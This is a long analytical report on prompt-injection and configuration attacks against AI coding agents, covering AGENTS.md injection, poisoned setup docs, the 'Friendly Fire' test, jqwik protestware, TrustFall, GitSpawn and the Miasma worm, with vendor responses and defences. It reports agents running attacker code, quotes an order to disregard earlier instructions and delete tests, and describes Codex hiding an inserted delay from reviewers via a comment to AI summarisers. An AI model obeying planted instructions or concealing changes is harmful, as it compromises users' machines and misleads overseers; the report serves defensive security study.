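Checking where a file was downloaded from would not catch an AGENTS.md written by a program on the same machine. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which Vaughan dates to 20 April 2026, describes a test of such a case. The company's security testers wrote a small program that printed "Hello, World!" and depended on a malicious library they had made. They then asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in a fresh, isolated environment with the agent's internet access turned off.

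Building the program ran the library's code. The library checked for a variable present in Codex's environment, so that it would do nothing on an ordinary developer's machine. When it found the variable, it wrote an AGENTS.md into the project with instructions to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and keep quiet about it. Codex added the delay. It also inserted a comment that asked AI summarisers not to mention the change, and the summary of the resulting pull request left it out.

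A reviewer who read or ran the modified program would have noticed that something was wrong, because the version NVIDIA published still has the old greeting. NVIDIA gives no success rate, and the test used Codex as it was in mid-2025. The test does show that an instruction file can take effect when it appears partway through a task, and that the file's author can use one agent to mislead another.

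NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the change in the code. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly increase that risk, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment. A library that can write an AGENTS.md is already running code, so it could tamper with the program directly.

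NVIDIA counters that a hijacked agent can adapt the attack to the code it finds, and that people are unlikely to keep up with reviewing everything agents write. This is plausible, but a five-minute delay in a tiny program is little evidence for it. OpenAI's reply seems stronger for this test. It doesn't apply to the Downloads case, where the attacker starts with no code running on the computer and gets the agent to run the first command.

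## Ordinary project documentation that leads to attacker code: two tests from 2026

Forever's AGENTS.md contained an order to install a package, and Codex refused a short version of it. In two tests from the summer of 2026, researchers wrote documentation of a kind that legitimate projects also contain, without any such order. The agents ran the attacker's code as part of the job the user had given them.

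0DIN, Mozilla's network for research into AI security flaws, published its test in June. Its researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running, and Claude Code ended up giving an attacker access to the machine. In July the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published an attack it called "Friendly Fire". Its researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to check a library for security problems, and both agents ran a malicious program that the library's README recommended.

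### 0DIN's test: an expected error and its documented fix

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe a repository for a fictional tool that puts applications online. Its setup notes had two steps, which were to install the required packages and then initialise the tool once before using it. Many real projects have a step like this.

The developer gave Claude Code the link and asked it to get the project running. Claude Code read the notes, installed the packages and tried to use the tool. The tool would not start, and its error message included the initialisation command. Claude Code ran that command, which started a script in the repository. The script looked up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to find internet addresses, and ran the record's contents as a command.

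The attacker controlled the record. Its contents opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine that lets an attacker type commands there as if they were the developer. The developer's terminal showed only two routine status lines, the second a message that the environment was ready.

Each step moved the harmful part further from the text Claude Code had in its context when it made its choice. It had the setup notes and the error message, and the command they named looked harmless. To learn more, it would have had to open the script, a plain text file in the same repository. Hall and Engelbrecht don't say whether it did.

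They describe every file in the repository as boring enough to pass review, but that seems to understate the danger of the script. A line that runs whatever text an outside server returns is dangerous no matter what the server returns today, and an experienced reviewer who opened the file would probably have objected to it. Claude Code could have found good evidence of danger one file away from the command it ran.

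Claude Code could have seen the payload only by looking up the record without running what it returned. Even then, a clean result would have proved little, because the attacker could have changed the record a minute later. A repository can therefore be harmless when someone reviews it and dangerous a week later, even though none of its files have changed. A scanner that examines only the repository will miss the payload.

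SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that the entire attack relies on the error. This may overstate the error's role, because the setup notes already included an instruction to run the same command. An agent that followed the notes in order would have reached the script without seeing an error. The error message repeats the instruction when the task has stalled and the agent is looking for a way to continue.

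Hall and Engelbrecht don't say which model they used, how many times they tried or which permission mode Claude Code was in. They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command and that every step after the request happened autonomously. This implies that either the mode skipped approval or the user had already allowed commands of this kind. A developer who was asked for approval would have seen only the initialisation command from the setup notes, and would probably have allowed it. 0DIN sells a scanner for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its test is good evidence that the chain can work, but it can't show how often the chain would work.

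### Friendly Fire: a security check recommended by the code under review

Friendly Fire, by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, came out on 8 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Khlaaf and Milanov took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files and a short note in the README. The note recommended running a script to find security problems before submitting changes, and the script started a malicious program. Nothing in the library's own code used the script or the program, so the agent's only reason to run them was the README.

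The user asked in a single line for security testing of the folder. The agent explored the project, found the recommendation, and inspected the script and the program. It concluded that they were safe and useful for the review, then ran the script without asking the user. In some runs it started the program directly.

The researchers tested Claude Code with three models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were standard Linux installations with no added hooks, skills or MCP servers. Claude Code ran in auto mode and Codex in auto-review. In both modes, a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The Hacker News noted that users had to choose these modes at the time, which limited the number of people exposed. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

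The attack also didn't require the user to mark the project folder as trusted. Attacks through a project's settings files usually do, but an agent can read a README in an untrusted folder. The attack could therefore affect someone who refuses to trust strangers' folders but still asks an agent to review strangers' code.

According to the AI Now Institute, a maintainer might deliberately add such files to a real library, or an attacker might break into the project and publish a tampered version. Some companies install updates automatically. If a company had an agent check each update for tampering, running the check would start the attack, even with no developer present.

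#### Noticing a mismatch and carrying on

In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files were not part of the real geopy but ran the program anyway. In other runs Opus 4.8 ran the program despite recognising that it didn't match the source code supplied with it.

The most troubling result of the test is probably that the models spotted something wrong but didn't treat it as a reason to stop or ask the user. Better models may therefore fail to resist these attacks even when they spot what is wrong. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that a more capable and more compliant agent may be better at carrying out whatever instruction reaches it. The test is too limited to show that newer models are worse. The institute doesn't say in how many runs this happened, or whether a model ever noticed the mismatch and refused.

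Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, saw a similar gap between what a model can work out and what it does. They tampered with projects' documentation, then had agents set up the projects. One agent installed a package with a misspelled name. When they later asked whether it had verified the package, it fully described the checks it had skipped.

Friendly Fire asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy's source code contained any attempts at prompt injection, and neither model found one. The question was about planted instructions, but the README note was worded like ordinary advice to contributors, so a model could recognise it as an attack only by working out what the program did.

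The institute published no success rate. It reports that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but not how many attempts failed, so nobody can use the test to rank the four models or estimate a user's risk. The more informative finding is that files designed for Sonnet 4.6 also worked, unchanged, on the other two Claude models and on a model from a different company. The researchers also succeeded with a version that used an instruction file instead of the README.

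### The jqwik message that Claude Code caught

A month before 0DIN published its test, Claude Code caught a much blunter instruction from jqwik, a library for testing Java programs. Nesbitt (2026), in *protestware for coding agents*, traces it to seven lines added in version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026. During a test run, the library printed a message saying to disregard earlier instructions and delete all the jqwik tests and code, then printed control characters that erased the message from a live terminal.

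A person watching the tests would therefore not have seen the message, but it remained in any output captured by another program, and coding agents capture output when they run tests. A user found it two days after the release.

The library's own maintainer, who considers generative AI unethical, wrote the message and described it as "openly communicated resistance". The release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) points out that nobody had stolen a password or broken into anything. Security scanners had little to find, since the library only printed a sentence.

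In Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*, the Java developer Ramon Batllet says Claude Code flagged the message. The AI Now Institute says Claude Code stopped the attack and other agents, which it doesn't name, did not.

Claude Code received 0DIN's error message the same way it received the jqwik message, as output from a program it had just run. But the jqwik message contained an order to disregard earlier instructions, which is the most familiar sign of prompt injection, and deleting the tests would have ruined the work the user wanted done. In 0DIN's test, running an initialisation command was the obvious way to do what the user had asked. Claude Code may have resisted the jqwik message because it fitted the task so badly.

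The two cases differ in other ways too, and 0DIN didn't name its model, so the comparison is loose. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues that provides better evidence. Explicit malicious instructions never succeeded against coding agents with strong defences, but the same payload succeeded 11.6–33.5% of the time when the researchers hid it in documentation that the agent reused.

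Test output is only one of the places where a library's author can put text in front of an agent. Nesbitt also lists error messages, warnings about outdated features, package descriptions and comments in copied source code.

### Helpfulness and error recovery as a pretext

Developers of coding agents work hard to make them recover from errors. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that often apologised when something failed instead of trying to fix it. Its developers added a component to turn error messages into "actionable instructions". The component sorts errors into six types, such as a missing file or a refused permission, and adds recovery advice to the model's context just before its next step.

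That design is sensible for genuine errors. But the advice also includes the error's wording, so text from a failing program could reach the model inside a message from the agent's own developers. There is no evidence that Claude Code works this way, and 0DIN's attack didn't depend on this, because the attacker wrote the error message and put the supposed fix in it.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "Trusted Executor Dilemma" for agents' difficulty telling malicious setup instructions from legitimate ones. Instructions in a README are especially persuasive because the agent reads them during a task to which they seem relevant. In tests, the researchers got a commercial agent to send out private data in up to 85% of attempts.

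Friendly Fire used relevance in the same way. Someone who asks for a security test wants the agent to find and run suitable checks, and the README described one. An agent that ignored the project's own test scripts would often do a worse job on a harmless library.

#### Would a human contractor have fallen for it?

Many people would have fallen for 0DIN's version. Suppose a contractor can't get an unfamiliar machine to start, and a label on the front says to press a certain switch first. Few people would call the contractor careless for pressing it. Developers do much the same when they follow a stranger's setup notes. In a study by Kao and colleagues, none of the 15 participants detected the planted instructions.

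The agent's behavior in Friendly Fire is harder to excuse. It is more like that of a contractor hired by a company to inspect a building for hazards. The contractor finds a note recommending a testing device left in the basement, sees that the device doesn't match its manual, and switches it on anyway. A competent inspector would bring their own equipment, because the company wanted the inspection in case the building was unsafe.

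Schneier, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, argues that people have an "interruption reflex", which makes them pause and think again when something feels wrong. A worker who is unsure can also ask a manager. Schneier thinks that language models lack this reflex, and calls this an engineering deficiency. The runs in which a model noticed a mismatch and continued illustrate the problem. Bagmar and Saraf make a similar point about installing software. A developer may catch a misspelled name or an unfamiliar address just before pressing Enter, but loses that chance when an agent runs the command.

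The AI Now Institute notes that attackers can also refine their files before an attack by showing them to a model, seeing which parts it flags as unsafe and changing those parts. A human contractor would soon recognise someone who tried this.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams on people misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits the way language models are built. The objection is fair for the jqwik message, since a person would never mistake a line of test output for an order from their employer. It is less convincing for 0DIN's test, where Claude Code accepted a false account of what a command was for, as a trusting person might.

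OpenAI argues that recognising a well-made injection is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. It therefore recommends asking what controls a company would place on a human in the agent's position.

### 0DIN's remedy: show everything a command will run

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script fetches, rather than judging the command only by its text. The researchers also advise developers to treat setup instructions from unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends.

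Such a display would probably have helped against 0DIN's own attack, since the user would have seen a script that runs text from an outside server. In an automatic mode, no user would be reading the display, but the reviewing model could use the same information. Friendly Fire would have been harder to stop because the agents in that test had already inspected the script and the program and judged them safe. A compiled program is also hard to show in a form a person can assess.

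The main drawback is that users would have much more to read. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and the company suspects that many do so by reflex. A prompt containing several scripts would be more informative but even easier to skip. Installing software can also involve a lot of other people's code. Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages.

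Also, an agent often can't know what a program will fetch until the program runs. It could try the program in an isolated environment first, but the attacker's server might return something harmless during the trial and something else during the real run. To make the display reliable, the agent would have to save what it fetched and run that exact copy, but then programs that need live data wouldn't work.

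Bagmar and Saraf propose a narrower, automatic check that verifies each package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. They report that it closed most of the gap in their own tests. Users have nothing extra to read unless the check finds a problem. It would not have caught 0DIN's script, though, because the script came with the repository, not from a package registry.

### AI Now's remedy: keep untrusted material away from agents that can run code

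The AI Now Institute recommends that AI agents not take in untrusted data if they can run arbitrary code or access a security-critical environment, including the machine they run on. The advice is for organisations with safety-critical operations that rely on open-source libraries or other outside data. In busy settings, the institute also discourages the stricter modes that ask a person to approve each action, because tired or hurried people would approve too much.

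This rule would have prevented both attacks. It works however convincing the documentation is, because a deceived agent still cannot run the attacker's program. 0DIN's remedy, by contrast, depends on someone or something judging the displayed code correctly.

The Hacker News calls the advice awkward for teams that adopted these agents to vet third-party code. These teams could still have a model read the code and report suspicious passages, but the model couldn't run tests to confirm a flaw. Outside the safety-critical organisations that the institute has in mind, the advice would rule out most ordinary use of a coding agent. Nearly every project contains libraries written by strangers, and the error messages and test output from those libraries are also untrusted data.

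Mahammadli agrees with the institute about the weakness but does not share its doubts about using AI for defence. In comments to Infosecurity Magazine, Mahammadli blamed letting one process read untrusted data, run commands and reach sensitive systems with only a safety classifier to restrain it. Mahammadli proposed separating those powers and adding stronger controls while the agent runs. For example, a company might let an agent read and run unfamiliar code on a temporary machine that holds no credentials.

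Like Mahammadli, the institute would let an agent read untrusted code, provided the agent couldn't act on it. They disagree about whether an isolated agent may run commands. The institute thinks isolation isn't dependable enough, and cites two vulnerabilities from 2026 in Claude Code's own sandbox. These show that isolation can fail, but the institute's researchers didn't try to escape from a sandbox in this test, so it's unknown whether isolation would have failed here. Mahammadli's approach seems more workable for teams that need to test outside code, though it requires setting up and maintaining separate machines.

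As an easier precaution, The Hacker News suggests that people who keep using agents this way watch for an agent that runs a script or program only because of instructions in a README. This is exactly what happens in Friendly Fire, but it also happens in the normal installation of many legitimate projects, so anyone who investigated every instance would spend a lot of time on harmless ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have answered

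The AI Now Institute told both companies about Friendly Fire and offered to help them reproduce it, although the attack falls outside their disclosure policies. Neither company had replied to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. Hall and Engelbrecht's account of the 0DIN test includes no response from Anthropic.

In March, before either test, OpenAI wrote that developers can't rely on filtering what an agent reads, and should design systems so that a successful deception does limited harm. It said an attacker needs a way to influence the agent, which it calls a "source", and an ability of the agent's that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, which it calls a "sink". The AI Now Institute would keep sources away from any agent that has a sink, whereas OpenAI would allow both but put safeguards on the dangerous action,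 such as asking the user before the agent sends sensitive information to a third party.

Anthropic has since moved further from the institute's advice by making auto mode the default for many users. It supported the change with an evaluation it had commissioned, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

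Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. In Willison's example, which is close to the 0DIN test, a package's documentation tells the agent to fetch files with a malicious helper program before running the tests. Willison is "not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against" this. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) gave some support to that doubt a few days later. With auto mode on, the newer Opus 5 ran untrusted code from the internet in 6 of 10 trials.

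## Code that runs when a developer trusts a project folder

In Friendly Fire, the user didn't have to trust the folder, but a model had to decide to run the attacker's program. When a user does trust a folder, the program around the model loads the project's settings, and some of these immediately start other programs. The attacker then has to deceive only the user, because the code runs before the model receives its first request. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction couldn't stop it.

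An ordinary pretext can give a developer a good reason to open a stranger's folder in an agent. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) gives as examples a take-home job test, an open-source project that needs debugging and a sample application from a new supplier. None of these involves anything that looks like an installer.

### What trust switches on

Teams keep settings inside a project so that everyone who copies it gets the same tools. If the settings include a local MCP server, the agent starts the server at the beginning of the session to get the list of tools to present to the model. The server runs as an ordinary process with the developer's permissions, even if the model never uses its tools.

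Session-start hooks behave in much the same way. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, explains that Claude Code's permission system can block the model's tool calls but not a session-start hook, which runs while the agent is loading. The hook's output also enters the model's context, so an attacker could use it to plant instructions, though Fogel considers this less reliable than running a command.

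A project in the VS Code editor can include tasks, which are stored commands that can run as soon as someone opens the project folder. According to *Configuration Files That Run Code* by SafeDep, which sells tools for checking open-source software, VS Code doesn't run tasks in an unfamiliar folder until the developer clicks to trust the folder.

A project can also set environment variables for Claude Code. These are easier to overlook because they don't have to contain a command. One variable lists the folders where the computer looks for programs, so a project can put its own folder first and have its program run in place of a real one with the same name.

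Approving a folder once covers every later session, and SafeDep describes two situations in which no trust prompt appears. A developer may download a malicious change into a folder they trusted months ago, or the agent may be running without a terminal, as it does on a build server. When SafeDep wrote, Gemini CLI warned the user again if a hook's command had changed, but Claude Code did not.

### TrustFall: four tools, one default answer

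Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, tested what happens when a developer accepts the trust prompt in a malicious project. The researcher, Rony Utevsky, needed only two small settings files. One defined an MCP server with an ordinary name such as "linter", and the other approved that server in advance. The harmful code could be inside the server's definition, so there was no separate script for a scanner to find.

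When the user pressed Enter, the server started, and Claude Code then displayed its normal screen with no sign that anything else was running. The same method worked on Gemini CLI and on the command-line versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The tools differed in how much their trust dialogs disclosed, as Adversa AI found:

| Tool | Dialog mentions MCP servers | Dialog lists the servers | Default answer |
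|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Adversa AI sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. But its evidence is stronger than that from most of the prompt-injection tests, because the outcome doesn't depend on how a model responds. The program starts the server every time, so one successful run shows nearly as much as a hundred would. The company also published a harmless version of the attack that opens a calculator, so others can check the result.

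Claude Code's dialog was more informative before version 2.1. It warned that the project's MCP file could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers switched off. The newer dialog asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder.

The trust dialog's wording is misleading. It describes what Claude Code may do later, inside one folder, but the MCP server starts immediately and can read login keys and other projects anywhere in the user's account. Adversa AI's claim that the dialog no longer mentions code execution isn't quite right, though, because the word "execute" is there.

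The company also objects that Claude Code has stricter protection against a similar danger. If a project's settings try to turn off approval prompts, Claude Code shows a second warning, in red, that defaults to refusal. A project that approves its own MCP servers does not trigger this warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings apply to different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them.

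Adversa AI calls the MCP setting strictly more dangerous. That is persuasive as a point about timing, because the server runs without any decision by Claude. It is less persuasive about what an attacker can reach, since Claude's own commands also run with the user's full rights once approval is off.

#### The build-server variant

A build server automatically tests proposed changes to a project. Anthropic publishes an add-on that runs Claude Code on GitHub's build servers, for instance to review pull requests. These servers have no terminal to show a trust dialog in, so Claude Code skips it. The add-on also approves the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker needs only the file that defines an MCP server.

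Adversa AI tried this on a repository of its own. Within seconds of the automated job starting, the MCP server had sent the machine's environment variables, including a fake secret the researchers had planted, to an outside address. On a real build server, the variables might include the keys a company uses to publish its software.

A project's exposure depends on whether the job runs on strangers' pull requests and what credentials it can reach. A server that runs a stranger's tests is already running the stranger's code, so a cautious team may have dealt with this risk before it added an agent, but a team that assumes Claude Code only reads the changes may not have. Adversa AI advises running Claude Code this way only on changes that a person has reviewed.

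### Datadog's tests: getting around the review of hooks

OpenAI has added a second check to Codex for hooks, a kind of project setting. According to Datadog Security Labs, version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects that the user hadn't trusted. Version 0.129.0 began to record a fingerprint of each hook's definition and to skip the hook until the user had reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. If someone later changes the definition, the fingerprint no longer matches and Codex asks the user to review the hook again.

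Codex's hook review has two gaps. The fingerprint covers the hook's definition but not the contents of any script it runs, so an attacker could change the script without triggering another review. The review also doesn't apply to MCP servers. Datadog's researchers added a local server to a project's Codex settings, and Codex started it as soon as they opened the trusted project, without anyone typing a request or approving a command.

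Claude Code has no equivalent review. The researchers avoided hooks, which developers have learned to look for, and used an environment setting instead. When Claude Code starts, it runs Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, to gather information about the project. The setting made it run a script called "git" from the project folder. That script ran the attacker's code and then called the real Git, so Claude Code carried on normally.

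Blocking this one setting would not solve the problem, because other programs read other environment values, and some treat them as code to load. Datadog therefore argues that any list of forbidden names will be incomplete. It offers a search for suspicious settings but warns that a project may be unsafe even if the search finds nothing. A reviewer would have to check every place an attacker could hide code. Datadog's main advice is to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Datadog sells a product that monitors coding agents, but following this advice doesn't require one.

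### GitSpawn and code that doesn't wait for trust

Other coding agents also run Git at start-up, as Claude Code does. On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven coding agents. Grith explains that they all use a Git setting whose value is a command, which Git runs when it refreshes its record of the project's files. An agent can trigger the command by checking the state of a project, without the model doing anything. According to Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026), the command runs before any user prompt and outside the agent's sandbox.

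The attack is harder to deliver than TrustFall because the setting is in Git's hidden folder, which an ordinary clone doesn't copy. Blake (2026), in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, notes that the victim has to receive the project as files, with that folder included. An attacker posing as a recruiter could send these files in an archive, but couldn't deliver the attack through a poisoned GitHub page.

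Four of the eight flaws had no patch when Rosales published. Hyrax lists Codex and Cursor as fixed, and Claude Code as fixed for one route but not for a second. Grith reproduced the attack and found that an often recommended Git protection from 2022 did not stop it. Clearing the setting on every Git call the agent makes did stop it, and Claude Code now does this.

Rosales had reported a related flaw in Cursor's command-line agent on 20 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a cloned repository could run a command outside the sandbox, even when the user had turned the sandbox on, before Cursor asked whether the user trusted the repository.

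### Fake job interviews

Criminals were exploiting trust prompts before most of this research appeared. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign called Contagious Interview, which has been active since at least December 2022. Attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency traders or AI companies, hold technical discussions with a developer, and then assign a coding exercise. The developer copies a project from a site such as GitHub and runs it, which installs a backdoor.

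In recent cases, the project can download a backdoor without the developer running it. When the developer opens the folder in VS Code, the editor asks whether they trust its authors. If they agree, a task in the project downloads the backdoor. The attackers then look for cloud credentials, signing keys, cryptocurrency wallets and password stores. Job applicants are under time pressure and want to make a good impression, so they find it hard to refuse to open the exercise. In a related trick, which resembles 0DIN's test on Claude Code, a fake interview site shows the applicant an invented technical error and a command to paste that will supposedly fix it.

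These cases show that people agree to this kind of trust prompt when an attacker gives them a reason. They involve VS Code, which is an editor, so they don't show that attackers are targeting coding agents specifically. Microsoft also advises defenders to watch for Cursor, as well as VS Code, suddenly starting a shell that downloads a script.

Microsoft doesn't say who is behind the campaign, but Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* attributes the activity to a group aligned with North Korea. In late March 2026, Trend Micro scanned public code sites and found 523 malicious VS Code task files and more than 750 repositories with hidden code that runs when someone builds the project. The task files are the better measure of attacks through the trust prompt, because the hidden code works with any editor.

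Neither number is a count of victims, because some of the repositories belonged to the attackers and one infected developer can contaminate several. A victim who commits the exercise or reuses parts of it may accidentally publish the task file, because file browsers usually hide the folder it is in. Trend Micro also found that the attackers use their remote access to add code to victims' repositories, then alter the history so that the change looks old.

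An attack that starts with a stranger's coding exercise can spread this way to a colleague's project. In March 2026, attackers altered all four repositories of Neutralinojs, a popular open-source project, and nobody noticed for three days. Trend Micro thinks a contributor had probably fallen for the interview trick first, but couldn't confirm it.

### npm packages with hooks for Claude Code

On 13 May 2026, SafeDep discovered five npm packages that contained hooks for Claude Code, according to its *Claude Code Hook Backdoors*. Singh reports in *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* that two accounts, "superbase" and "micresoft", published all five within an hour. The packages imitated real ones from Supabase and Microsoft, with plausible version numbers and, in at least one case, a full copy of the genuine code.

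Each package contained the same credential-stealing program. It ran once when the developer installed the package, which is a conventional attack. Each package also had a Claude Code settings file with a hook to run the program again at the start of every session. Singh warns that the hook can remain after the developer removes the package.

The hook might not have worked in practice. npm puts a package's files in a subfolder for dependencies, whereas Claude Code reads the settings of the project that the user opens. Something would have to copy the hook into the developer's own project for it to run there. Singh mentions that a person might do this but doesn't show the malware doing it. The theft at installation is therefore well established, but repeated theft at each session is only a risk that the files created.

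OSV's *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026), a record in a public database of malicious packages, counts three packages rather than five because it covers only one of the two accounts. Google's open-source security team, quoted in the record, links the package to IronWorm, a wider campaign whose malware steals publishing credentials and uses them to spread. Neither report says how many people installed the packages.

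If a hook like this does reach a project, the developer will usually have trusted that folder already, so Claude Code won't ask again.

### Miasma: one commit, many tools

The Miasma worm spread through changes to existing projects, including well-known ones. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a commit made on 3 June 2026 to mantine-datatable, a library for displaying tables. The commit was presented as a dependency update, but it updated no dependencies and instead added one large malicious program and five ways to start it.

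The attacker added session-start hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and a VS Code task that ran when someone opened the folder. The attacker also replaced the project's test command, so running the tests would start the program too. For Cursor, the attacker added a rule telling the agent to run the program during project setup. Only the Cursor rule depended on a model following an instruction. In other projects, SafeDep found the same program attached to package managers for PHP and Ruby, which have no trust prompt.

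The program stole credentials for cloud services, package registries and GitHub, and used the stolen GitHub access to add itself to more projects. The same commit reached five of the library maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds, which SafeDep takes as a sign of automation. A search of GitHub found the hooks in 123 repositories, but this doesn't show how many machines were infected. The true number of repositories was probably higher, because the search covers only part of the site. None of these reports shows how many people caught the worm by opening a folder rather than by installing one of the npm packages it also infected.

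#### Microsoft's repositories

Microsoft was the best-known victim. SafeDep found that the attacker used a real contributor's stolen access token to alter the company's durabletask project, and dated the commit to 2020 to attract less attention. On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. Build jobs at other companies stopped working because they relied on some of those repositories.

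The evidence doesn't show that the worm reached all 73 repositories, although many later accounts, including Fogel's, assume it did. GitHub may disable a repository as a precaution, and OpenSourceMalware called the connection circumstantial when it published the list. SafeDep names two Microsoft repositories on the list that contained the planted hooks. In 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, Microsoft confirmed that it had taken repositories down while it investigated. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that Microsoft later said they were back after a review.

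#### Who was behind it

It isn't clear who ran the June campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Miasma appears to be a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, whose code a group called TeamPCP released publicly in mid-May, so anyone could have adapted it after that. Tenable traces the wider campaign to one developer's credential, which had been among other stolen data for seven weeks, but SafeDep couldn't confirm how the attacker gained access to the mantine-datatable repositories.

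The author names on the commits don't show who wrote the malware. A successor called Hades appeared within days, and one of its files had "claude" as the author. Fogel shows that whoever made the commit set this name deliberately, so it isn't evidence that an AI agent wrote the malware.

#### Later versions

The Hades malware looked for the configuration files of fourteen AI tools, and planted hooks for some and instructions to the model for others. Fogel points out that defenders need different controls for hooks and for instructions. Hades also made recovery more dangerous, because it tried to delete the user's home folder if the victim cancelled the stolen GitHub token while the malware was still running.

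Once the worm family is on a machine, it can also run code without the developer trusting a project, because hooks in the user's own settings don't depend on that trust. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes a part of Mini Shai-Hulud that searches the user's home folder for coding agents' settings and adds a hook to each. It keeps existing hooks, so the tools the developer relies on continue to work.

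### Whether trusting a folder is consent

Anthropic reviewed TrustFall and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary, so a user who accepts it has agreed to everything in the project's configuration, including the MCP servers. In October 2025, Anthropic did fix a flaw that let a project's MCP server start before the user had answered the dialog, because the user had not yet agreed to run it.

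This position is consistent, and there are good arguments for it. Someone who chooses to run a stranger's installer has accepted whatever it does, and the result isn't considered a flaw in the operating system. Package managers run a project's commands without requesting approval, so a coding agent that requests it once is stricter than much of the software developers already use. More approval prompts might not help either, because Claude Code's users approve nearly every one they see.

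In reply, Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary where it likes, but argues that a reasonable person would read "trust this folder" as a statement about the code in it, not as permission to start programs with access to the whole account. Help Net Security notes that developers have long copied unfamiliar projects to look at them before deciding whether to run anything. A developer who does this may open a project in an agent to find out whether it is safe, but has to declare it safe before the agent will start.

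Datadog Security Labs agrees with Anthropic about what trust means in practice, and tells developers to treat trusting a project as equivalent to running its setup script. But it says it can be impossible to tell which projects deserve trust, which makes the user's agreement weak protection even if it is real.

The researchers have the better case on the dialog's wording. Claude Code's old dialog contained the warning they want, and Gemini CLI names the servers it is about to start, so it is clearly practical to be more honest with developers about what they are approving. This would help most with strangers' projects. Even there, server names are of limited use because an attacker can call a server "linter", so developers would need to see the command it runs.

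Better wording would have done much less against Miasma. Developers trusted those projects because they knew the authors, which Fogel considers reasonable, but the malicious files came from someone using a colleague's stolen token. Users also don't meaningfully consent to files that arrive after they have answered the trust prompt, or on a build server where there is nobody to ask. In these cases, an agent has to ask again when something changes, or refuse to take certain settings from a project at all.

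Adversa AI proposes that Claude Code still let projects define MCP servers, but accept approval only from settings outside the project. Each new server would need its own approval, with refusal as the default. Every member of a team that shares its tools would have to opt in once, but that small inconvenience seems worthwhile to keep a project from approving its own programs.

### What the vendors changed

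Codex has changed the most, adding a separate review of hooks. This is the clearest case of a vendor deciding that trust in a folder shouldn't cover everything inside it. Datadog only presumes that attacks of this kind were the reason. In its August tests, the review still didn't cover MCP servers.

Anthropic made narrower changes to Claude Code. After the October fix, it addressed a setting in January 2026 that redirected the agent's traffic, and another in March that let a project skip the trust dialog. Adversa AI says the January patch stopped projects from supplying the redirecting setting. In Forever's test in October, Claude saved such a redirection in a folder's settings, which suggests that the block didn't cover every settings file in a project. Anthropic made no change in response to TrustFall.

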